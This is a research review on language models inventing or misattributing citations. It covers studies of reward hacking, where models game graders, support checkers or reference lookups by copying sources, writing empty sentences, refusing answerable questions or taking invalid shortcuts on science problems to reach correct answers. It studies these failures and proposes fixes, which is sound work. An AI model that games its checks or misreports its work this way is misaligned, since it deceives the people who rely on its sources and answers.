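$$\frac{38 + 856/2}{904} \approx 51.5\%.$$

Nearly all the ties must be pairs in which neither answer cited anything, since about 850 of the 3,600 post-trained answers had no citations. The model chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the 48 pairs that were not ties. Quantity clearly drives the 86%, but 48 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of appearance.

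*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, an LLM pipeline checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. These correlations suggest that most voters did not open the links, though answers with many citations may also be better in other ways.

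Researchers who could consult the sources had different preferences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, the researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose it, although they liked a wider variety of sources. Four LLM judges rated the same pairs without access to the sources. None significantly preferred more citations, and the only one trained as a reward model was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose the answer with more.

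LLM judges without access to sources can react to how references look. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the words in the titles or changed the years, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links so that titles pointed to the wrong pages lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. None of these tests used a realistic invented reference, the most important case here.

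An evaluator that rewards unchecked citations is therefore realistic, though some evaluators don't reward them. Naboulsi did not test the reward signals used to train Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

### Why the reward explanation remains unproven

With twelve checkpoints, fabrication rose about as steeply on obscure questions as on questions with well-known sources, contrary to the prediction that it would concentrate on obscure ones. However, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the rise was, if anything, slightly less steep on obscure questions.

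This counts against Naboulsi's specific prediction more than against reward hacking in general. An evaluator who never looks up references would reward an invented one equally on all three kinds of question, so a model trained to please that evaluator might also show a broad rise.

Ordinary instruction-following would also produce a broad rise. Post-training teaches models to do as they are told, so a model asked for two citations, with no way to check them, will write two whether or not it knows any. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the explanation, but not instruction-following. To separate the effects of instruction-following and reward, one would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results, but Naboulsi only observed checkpoints that others had trained.

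The study also can't show whether post-training leads models to cite real papers for claims those papers don't make. Naboulsi had planned to report such citations separately, as a cleaner sign of reward hacking. The recorded rate is zero, but the judge was instructed not to assess whether the source supported the claim, so the zero is not evidence that models made no such citations.

Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. This might lead to a cheap check for anyone with access to a model's weights, but Naboulsi cautions that the result does not show that the model knows a citation is fake.

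### How far to trust the fabrication rates

The differences between models and prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates. Only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand. In a sample of 150 chosen to include many fabrications, the automated labels caught 78% of the citations Naboulsi considered fabricated, and 78% of the "fabricated" labels were correct.

The judge also became more likely to classify citations as fabricated during the run. The rate was 37% for the first 16,500 citations, 49% for the next 7,500 and 50% for the rest, although the mix of material hardly changed. The judge searched less during the middle period, and its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern when its searching recovered. Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected some training stages more than others ($p = 0.83$). The evidence is less reassuring for the prompts ($p = 0.12$), but drift probably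 can't explain an effect as large as that of asking for citations.

The database lookup also made the opposite error, accepting fabricated citations as real. Naboulsi checked 20 accepted citations and found that 8 were fabricated. The judge then reviewed 6,852 accepted citations and classified 27% as fabricated, including some with an identifier that led to a different real work. Without this correction, the effect of asking for citations would still be large, at 33.5 points instead of 47.8.

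All the models are open, have between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and could not search, so the results may not apply to current chatbots. In Romanov and colleagues' test, for example, three leading agents with web access invented no citations.

### Science problems graded by the final answer

Grading by the final answer has a similar weakness, because a correct guess scores as well as a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) examines how often language models take invalid shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found the right primes. It got full credit without the number-theoretic reasoning that the problem was meant to test.

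Trying out candidates can be a shortcut, but it is legitimate if the problem calls for it and the solver rules out the alternatives. To apply this distinction at scale, Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions and used the labels to calibrate a panel of three LLM judges.

| Problem set | Solutions flagged as using an invalid shortcut |
|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% |
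| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4% |

These are percentages of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. On the two harder sets, models used a shortcut to reach between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of their answers marked correct. GPT-4.1 scored 10.1%, but only 5.7% of its solutions were both correct and properly derived.

The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat all their rates as lower bounds. But if these error rates held everywhere, the judges would overcount shortcuts in any set where fewer than about 30% of solutions actually used one, so the rates would be lower bounds only where shortcuts are common. The false alarm rate must be much lower on the easy problems, where the judges flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so the rise with difficulty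 is probably real even if the exact percentages are inaccurate.

The rate depends on more than difficulty. Among the harder benchmarks, the physics set PHYBench had the lowest rate, at 16%, perhaps because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and test than whole numbers.

Permission to give up made a large difference, as it did in Naboulsi's study. Ren and colleagues tried four prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say it could not solve the problem rigorously. With the strictest prompt, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, models gave up on 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. About three fifths of the lost accuracy came from answers reached by shortcuts, and the rest came from properly derived solutions that the models no longer produced.

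Ren and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. If reinforcement learning rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking always scores at least as well as giving up. They present this as a conjecture and did not train a model to test it. Their comparison of successive model versions doesn't clearly support it. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. In the Claude Opus series it fell from 50.3% with version 4.5 to 20.4% with 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with 4.8. If the newer models had more training of this kind, as seems likely, the simplest form of the conjecture would predict a rise with each version. Developers may have changed their rewards to discourage shortcuts, but Ren and colleagues had no access to the training and could not check.

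## Reference lists repaired to pass a lookup

A model can use a lookup to repair a finished reference list without further training. Software checks the list and reports the failed entries to the model, which fixes them until the list passes. Several groups have shown that such repairs work well as measured by the lookup, but none tested whether the repaired references support the sentences that cite them.

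### MedResearchBench

*Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi et al., 2026) compared six AI research systems on three clinical epidemiology tasks, using data from NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey. Its benchmark, MedResearchBench, scores the resulting papers on six dimensions. Programs verify the citations and check compliance with reporting standards, and several LLM judges grade the text.

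A system's total score depends heavily on its citations. A fixed rule caps the total if the system's citation score on a task is too low, and four of the six systems hit the cap. The share of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8% across systems.

Shi et al. then gave the best system a repair step, in which several agents verify the references and replace those that fail. Its citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9 and its total from 68.9 to 81.8. The total therefore rose by 12.9 points, but the better citations would have added only 8.5 if all six dimensions counted equally. Either citations count for about a quarter of the total, or the repair also lifted the cap or changed something else.

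Matt Spick, who reviewed the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews, objects that the benchmark checks only whether a replacement exists in Crossref or PubMed, not whether it is relevant to the claim. A system could therefore get the same gain by replacing each invented reference with any real paper. Spick concludes that automated checks of this kind are "easily gamed". That goes further than the evidence, because the agents may have found suitable papers and deserved the higher score.

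Shi et al. reach a more optimistic conclusion in their preprint. They recommend automated citation verification as a core metric for AI scientific writing, and they suggest that having several agents check the work can turn text that merely reads well into scholarship that readers can trust. According to Spick, Shi et al. acknowledge as a limitation that the repair step raises the score so much. The recommendation is sensible, since a system that invents a third of its references is worse than one that invents few. But the claim about trust needs evidence that the cited papers support the statements that cite them.

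Shi et al. also report that a single LLM judge ranked the repaired system last, with 55.5 points, while the full benchmark ranked it first. They take this as a sign that LLM judges are too subjective to use alone. But the judge's low score may reflect faults that a lookup cannot detect, and only experts reading the papers could tell which ranking was more accurate.

Citations may have decided the ranking partly because the other dimensions did little to separate the systems. Spick notes that all the systems scored highly on reporting standards, and that low scores for numerical accuracy might come from the software that extracts the numbers. The samples are also small. The 2.9% figure comes from a list of 49 references, of which one failed and one was corrupted, but Spick points out that two out of 49 is 4.1%.

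### Dead and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested a similar loop on web links. They first examined about 23,000 links from ten models and agents with web search. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links did not open. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that rule, 3.0% to 13.3% of all links were invented.

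Google's deep research agent had the worst rate. OpenAI's also had many dead links (10.1%), but about two thirds of those had once led to real pages. The paper counts a real page as invented if the archive never copied it, so its claim that its rates of invention are lower bounds is doubtful.

To repair the links, the team wrote a short program called urlhealth that tests a link and looks for an archived copy. Three models could call it while answering 435 expert-written questions and correct their links over several rounds.

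| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The last column covers every link a model proposed during the process. Paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors account for most of it. When the team opened 600 unclassified links from uncorrected answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share also holds after the repair, about 1.2% to 3% of the links were still dead, depending on the model, rather than less than 1%. That is still a large improvement, especially for GPT-5.1.

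There is no sign that models lowered their count of dead links by switching to pages that the tool cannot read. The tool could not classify about 20% of links in the uncorrected answers and about 18% after the repair, though the mix of models may differ.

The loop works only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

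Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch did not test whether the cited pages supported the claims. They call whether a page exists the "logically prior question". In Onweller and colleagues' test, all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check.

The paper also doesn't report how many dead links the models deleted and how many they replaced. Deleting a link leaves a claim without a source, while replacing it may misattribute the finding. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question in the paper's main test and 11.1 with the tool, but this drop may overstate how many it deleted. The main test took its links from the search tool's results, so it may have counted pages that the answers never cited.

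### Corrected BibTeX entries

A repair that only corrects the details of a reference is less likely to cause displacement, because it does not choose a new source. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. They got 92.7% of the fields right for widely cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, so they evidently relied on memory even when they searched.

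In the repair, a program fetches the paper's record from a bibliographic service, and the model merges that record with its own entry, field by field. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%. It also made 0.8% of the previously correct fields wrong. Neither of the other two studies measured this.

Before merging, the program compares the two titles to make sure that the record belongs to the right paper. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of words in the titles, without common words such as "of" and "the". The merge goes ahead only if

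$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\ \ge\ 0.3.$$

This is a loose test. The invented titles "Effect of a low-salt diet on blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension" and "Low-salt diet and stroke in adults with mild hypertension" share six of ten different words and score 0.6, so the program would treat them as a match. As a second safeguard, the model is instructed to keep its own entry if the titles differ.

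The test was also easier than real use, because the benchmark supplied the right paper's link or DOI for the program to look up. Someone correcting a doubtful reference usually has no identifier known to be correct. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the identifier and call the tool themselves, their share of correct fields rose only from 80.9% to 85.3%, and they introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision, but the supplied identifiers probably explain part of it. When the program did the lookup, GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the details it had taken from a different paper, compared with 15.1% when it did the lookup itself.

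Another possible problem is that the same service supplied both the corrections and much of the answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch respond that the gains were larger in the three fields where they compared the key with independent databases. But those databases contained only about half of the papers they looked up, so the response is only partly convincing.

This experiment could not test whether the cited papers support the claims attributed to them, because the models wrote reference entries for named papers and there were no sentences citing them. If an author attributes a finding to the wrong paper, the tool will correct the page numbers in the reference but leave the misattribution in place.

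### Checking references before the model writes

Some research systems run the lookup before writing rather than after. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes an agent that builds a bibliography from open indexes, checks each entry by identifier and by title, and gives the writing model only the entries that pass. The paper says this catches any "fabricated or mis-attributed reference", but the only misattributions it can catch are wrong authors and similar details. The model can still cite the closest paper on the list for a claim that none of the listed papers makes.

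*Paper Pilot* (2026) instead lets the model leave a placeholder where it has no source. In a benchmark built on real arXiv papers, this rule eliminated fabricated citations and left placeholders in the gaps. A placeholder looks worse than a real but irrelevant paper, and a lookup would reject it, but it shows the author where evidence is missing.

The system in *ScientistOne* (2026) reads up to 100 papers in full on each topic and checks every claim against its source before releasing the text. *ScientistOne* also audited other research systems and found that those that did not retrieve their sources hallucinated up to 21% of their references. Of these three designs, only *ScientistOne* includes a check that could catch a misattributed finding.

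### The pressure to pass

Authors have growing reasons to make sure their references pass a lookup, since ICLR and the Association for Computational Linguistics both checked for invented references in 2026. arXiv also has a one-year ban, which requires "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, according to Tay. Such evidence includes invented references, leftover chatbot comments and placeholder data. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. The rule comes from posts on X by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, not from a formal policy page.

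Publishers have acted in individual cases. Tay cites two Springer Nature retractions, one of a machine-learning book because the publisher could not verify 25 of its 46 references, and one of a journal article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. Topaz and colleagues, who audited PubMed Central, recommend automated checks before peer review and screening of papers already in print, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. They also want indexing services to show whether anyone has checked a paper's references, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*.

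These measures make sense, because nobody can have read a paper that does not exist. An author who learns that a reference is invented could cut the sentence or search for real evidence. But it is quicker to insert a real paper with a suitable title, and none of these rules would detect that. Labeling the references as checked could make matters worse if readers assumed that someone had also checked whether the papers support the claims.

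Authors can already run such checks themselves. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) presents a tool that runs on the author's own computer and is fast enough to use after every revision. It checks whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims that cite them, so an author who revises until the warnings stop would at least have to pass more than a lookup.

### The missing before-and-after test

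No published experiment seems to have measured how well citations support their sentences before and after the references are repaired to pass a lookup. The closest studies repair citations that fail a support check.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested three ways to repair short research briefs written by a small model, with 63 tasks for each method. The original drafts scored 0.437 on faithfulness to their sources and 0.385 on citation recall, which measures how much of the text has the citations it needs. All three repairs raised faithfulness by dropping or moving the citations on weak claims, but this lowered recall. A combined score therefore stayed between about 0.17 and 0.19 for every method. If only faithfulness had been measured, the repairs would have looked like a clear success.

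A test of lookups could borrow the design of *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applied three repairs to the same 916 answers. The answers contained 7,926 claims, and a verifier marked 3,014 of them for repair.

| Repair | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| Remove every marked claim | 4,912 (62%) |
| Replace it with text from the source, or remove it | 5,678 (72%) |
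| Rewrite it, or failing that use text from the source, or remove it | 6,284 (79%) |

Because every repair starts from the same answers and the same verdicts, any difference in the results comes from the repair itself.

A test of displacement would likewise start with five copies of the same set of drafts. In the first, software deletes every reference that fails the lookup. In the second, a model replaces those references knowing only that they failed. In the third, the model may insert a replacement only after reading it and finding that it supports the sentence. The fourth stays unchanged. The model revises the fifth without seeing any lookup results, to show whether revision alone changes the citations.

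Raters who do not know which copy they are reading then compare every citation with the full text of its source, including citations that passed the initial lookup, since a repair can spoil good ones. Misattributed findings should be counted per sentence of the original draft, so that deletions don't inflate the rate.

The raters should also record whether any paper supports the sentence. A model may have invented a reference because no real study reports the finding, as with the unanswerable questions in Naboulsi's experiment. Any replacement reference would then misattribute the claim, so the right repair is to remove it.

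The test need not be large. Suppose a model replaces $F$ fabricated references in a draft of $N$ sentences, with one citation each, and a share $u$ of the replacements do not support their sentences. The replacements then add $uF/N$ misattributed findings per sentence. To estimate $u$ to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, raters would need to read about

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.10^2}\approx 96$$

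replacements, or somewhat more if several come from the same draft. At the highest fabrication rate in MedResearchBench, about 260 references would contain that many fabrications. At a rate of 3%, it would take about 3,200. Shi et al. could make a start by rating the replacements that their repair step has already produced.

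## Models trained to satisfy a source-support checker

Training a model against a support check should be safer than using a lookup, because each sentence has to agree with its source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way and found that copying the source was the easiest way to pass. When they penalized copying, the models wrote less informative sentences or declined to answer.

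### A reward for supported sentences

Each model received a question with up to five retrieved passages and was prompted to answer in its own words. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a fairly small language model used as the checker, estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence. A sentence counted as supported if this probability was at least 0.5. The reward $R$ is the share of supported sentences, so an answer with three supported sentences out of four has a reward of 0.75.

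Pham and colleagues call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Every other sentence is *authored*. An authored sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it when given only the question. For example, "The song was released" is a vacuous answer to a question about a song.

To turn the reward into changes in the model, the team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this study. Answer $i$ then gets an *advantage*, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

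$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight answers score the same, nothing changes.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training makes all of its sentences more likely or all of them less likely, whether they are good or bad. Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers. One has three supported sentences, one of them copied, so its reward is 1. The other has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation 1/6, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training would make the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the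 reward also encourages omission.

The team also calculated how GRPO would treat sentences that the original models had written. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would make 75.5% of the authored, informative and supported ones more likely, compared with 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and only 20.7% of the authored ones without support. So GRPO would discourage most unsupported authored sentences, but it would encourage copied sentences almost as often as sound authored ones.

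### Why copying pays

Suppose a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences is copied and the rest are authored. Let $s_c$ be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and $s_a$ the share of the authored ones. Then

$$R=(1-\rho)\,s_a+\rho\,s_c=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

If the checker marks copied sentences as supported more often than sentences the model writes itself, $s_c-s_a$ is positive and the reward rises as the model copies more. With $s_a=0.85$ and $s_c=0.97$, raising the copied share from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the reward from 0.874 to 0.946, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

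These invented values are close to real ones. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers, the checker found no support for 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. Across four models and four question sets, authored sentences lacked support 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

Copied sentences mostly deserve the higher scores the checker gives them. In another dataset, RAGTruth, human labels for over 131,000 sentences show errors in 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. A better checker would therefore still reward copying. But a copied sentence is reliable because of its source, so a model can earn the reward without learning to describe a source accurately.

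When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from an original model, without further training, the share of copied text also rose for every model and question set.

### What training changed

The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B performed on ASQA after different kinds of training on this reward. "Exact match" is the percentage of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's text.

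| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Vacuous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
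| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them had no authored sentence. They also contained far fewer of the correct short answers. Anyone who watched only the reward would have seen a model whose sentences were almost always supported.

Copying more sentences explains only part of the rise. At the original support rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 95.8, three points below what GRPO reached. The rest probably came from copying longer stretches and dropping sentences likely to fail the check.

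The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty limits how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. GRPO normally includes it, but the "plain" version leaves it out. With the penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative.

Pham and colleagues argue that no other strength of penalty would have solved the problem. In theory, training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ leads towards a model that writes answer $y$ with probability

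$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write an answer with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 2/3. The ideal trained model would favour the first by about 4,000 to 1 at the study's penalty strength, $\beta = 0.04$, but by only 2.3 to 1 at $\beta = 0.4$. However, a stronger penalty weakens the preference in the same way whether the higher reward came from copying or from better writing. This argument is convincing for the ideal model, but a short training run does not reach that ideal, and the team tested only one nonzero penalty strength.

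The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward for each copied word, just enough that a copied sentence would receive no more reward than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal contains no copied text, and the checker must have accepted most refusals as supported, since the reward could not otherwise have reached 92.0. Across the study's four models and five question sets, 47% of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

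Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of scoring new answers during training. Here, the answer with the higher reward in each pair was preferred. DPO also increased copying, and some of the increase remained when the two answers in every pair contained similar amounts of copied text.

It is hard to predict which shortcut a model will take. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied. It settled on sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released", which earned a reward of 99.8 while its exact-match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

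### Credit for each authored sentence

Pham and colleagues propose a method called authored-sentence credit (ASC), which rewards sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise, if the checker gives it a probability $p$ above 0.5, its credit is

$$r=1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

A sentence with $p=0.6$ gets a reward of 0.26, one with $p=0.9$ gets 0.85, and one with $p=1$ gets 1. The model therefore gets more reward for writing sentences that the checker rates as almost certainly supported than for writing ones that barely pass.

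ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. In the two-answer example, if the four good sentences earn full credit and the other two earn none, the mean credit of the six sentences is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

| Sentences | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer: two authored and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
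| Second answer: two authored and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer: one unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

The team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of which it had not used in training. A different, larger model, Gemma-4-31B, judged which authored sentences lacked support. At the median across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by 38%, and a separate checker found 46% more supported authored sentences per answer.

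The figures below are averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five question sets. The "sentence reward" is a simpler version of ASC that gives one point for every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones.

| Training | Authored sentences in error | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
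| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

All three alternatives to ASC also lowered the error rate of authored sentences, by a median of 31% to 36% across the 20 combinations. Training on support mostly increased copying, emptiness and refusal, and did not generally make the models' own sentences less reliable. But a lower error rate doesn't prove that a model describes sources better, because the rate can also fall when the model stops attempting difficult sentences. The model with the copy penalty had the lowest error rate in the table, but it refused four out of five questions.

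Both tests in ASC seem necessary. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33.3% of its words, more than before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

### How large the improvement is

ASC's median reduction of 38% is in the rate of unsupported sentences, and ASC also increases the total number of sentences. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell much less, by about 11% at the median, based on the paper's rounded figures. It fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, but the drop was statistically significant in only four. A reader would therefore get considerably more sound information but nearly as many unsupported sentences.

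Human annotators found a smaller reduction in the error rate than the judge model, Gemma, did. For each of 250 questions, they read one of Llama-3.1-8B's own sentences from before ASC training and one from after. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a relative drop of 25%, compared with 38% under Gemma for the same model and question set. Gemma's error rates are also lower because the team counted a sentence as an error only when Gemma rejected it with near certainty. The improvement is probably real ($p=0.01$), but about a quarter of the model's own sentences were still unsupported after training.

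The claim that only ASC avoids shortcuts depends partly on how a shortcut is defined. Pham and colleagues flag a method if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rise by more than three percentage points, or if answers shrink below 85% of their original length. Under that rule, the three alternatives took a shortcut in 55 of 60 results and ASC in none. Raising the three-point limit to ten reduces the 55 to 29. The sentence reward often exceeds the three-point limit only slightly, since its median increase in copying is 3.8 points.

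Two LLM judges also saw little difference between whole answers from ASC and from the sentence reward, preferring ASC's in about 51% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Against the original models, ASC's win rates were 51.0% and 49.1%. In 75 pairs, people preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. That difference could be due to chance. ASC's advantage is clearer in counts of supported sentences than in these overall preferences.

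Training with ASC makes models refuse less often, because it gives no credit for saying that the passages lack an answer. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Gemma classified about 85% of the original models' refusals as responses to questions the passages did not answer, and ASC-trained models answered most of those questions. When the original model had rightly refused, Gemma chose the ASC-trained model's answer only 32% of the time.

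Including some questions that the supplied text can't answer in the training data might fix this. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. Models trained only on unanswerable questions refused far too often, and models trained only on answerable ones answered too often. A moderate mixture generally worked best. Nobody seems to have combined such a mixture with ASC.

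ASC also does not test for relevance. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, one ASC-trained model ended its answer with the schedule for paying out jackpots over 30 years. The passage supported this detail, but it was irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant true claims are also a problem for rewards based on factual precision.

### When copying is the goal

Some researchers train models to copy text from their sources. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that a quoted passage is its own evidence and that paraphrasing can introduce errors. They are particularly concerned with medical questions, where patients may be unable to tell whether an answer reflects its source.

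One method prompts a model to write several answers with different amounts of copying from the source, filters them for support, fluency and relevance, and then trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer answers that copy more. Llama-3-8B trained this way on only 365 examples scored 92.8% on FaithEval, while the best alternative scored 80.2% with 18,000 examples.

In this test, however, the passages make false statements, and the model scores by following them. Following a passage is useful if it is newer than the model's training data, but harmful if it is wrong. A support check can't distinguish these cases. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) therefore trains a reward model to judge first whether a sentence follows its source and then, separately, whether it is correct.

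Long and colleagues also tested prompts on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical abstracts. With a prompt that asked for citations, DeepSeek-V3's answers scored 75.9 on a support checker from the MiniCheck family. Having the model revise its answers until they copied enough of the source text raised the score to 87.4. Such checkers give copied text higher scores, so some of the gain was to be expected, but the human labels on RAGTruth suggest that copying also prevents errors.

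The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and colleagues want answers with few errors, which copying achieves. Pham and colleagues want models that can describe a source accurately in new words, but they accept that plain support rewards are enough when an application prefers quotation. A doctor looking up a dose, for example, may well be better off with the exact sentence from the guideline.

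A literature review has to combine findings from different papers as well as quote them. A sentence such as "three of the five trials found no effect" does not appear in any of the five papers, so a model has to write it. Hirsch and colleagues found that research agents made far more mistakes when they combined information from several pages than when they extracted text from one. A reward that favours copying would make models less likely to write the kind of sentence they most need to improve.

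### Support combined with other rewards

Models trained only for correct answers, with no reward for source support, can have the opposite problem and become less faithful to the source. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied text. When only correct answers were rewarded, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy barely changed, from 69.3 to 69.9, but the share of answers faithful to the text fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. *GRACE* (2026) found a similar drop in another test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

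Nie and colleagues also rewarded the model for each sentence of its reasoning that a checker found faithful to the text. The model began writing true steps that added nothing, so the team added penalties for repeating earlier content. Removing the penalty for uninformative steps lowered average faithfulness and accuracy by only one to two points, so this shortcut was much less damaging than the ones Pham and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the model still had to reach the right answer.

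*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trained a model for medical reasoning from evidence, is the closest of these experiments to scientific writing. Its reward combines accuracy with faithfulness, and a "gate" withholds credit for a correct answer if the reasoning is unfaithful.

| Reward | Accuracy | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without any faithfulness signal | 74.8% | 28.5% |

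Accuracy was almost the same in all three versions, so an accuracy test alone would have missed a sixfold difference in fabrication. The result is encouraging for support rewards, but medical questions with known answers provide a second training signal that is usually unavailable for a paragraph of a literature review.

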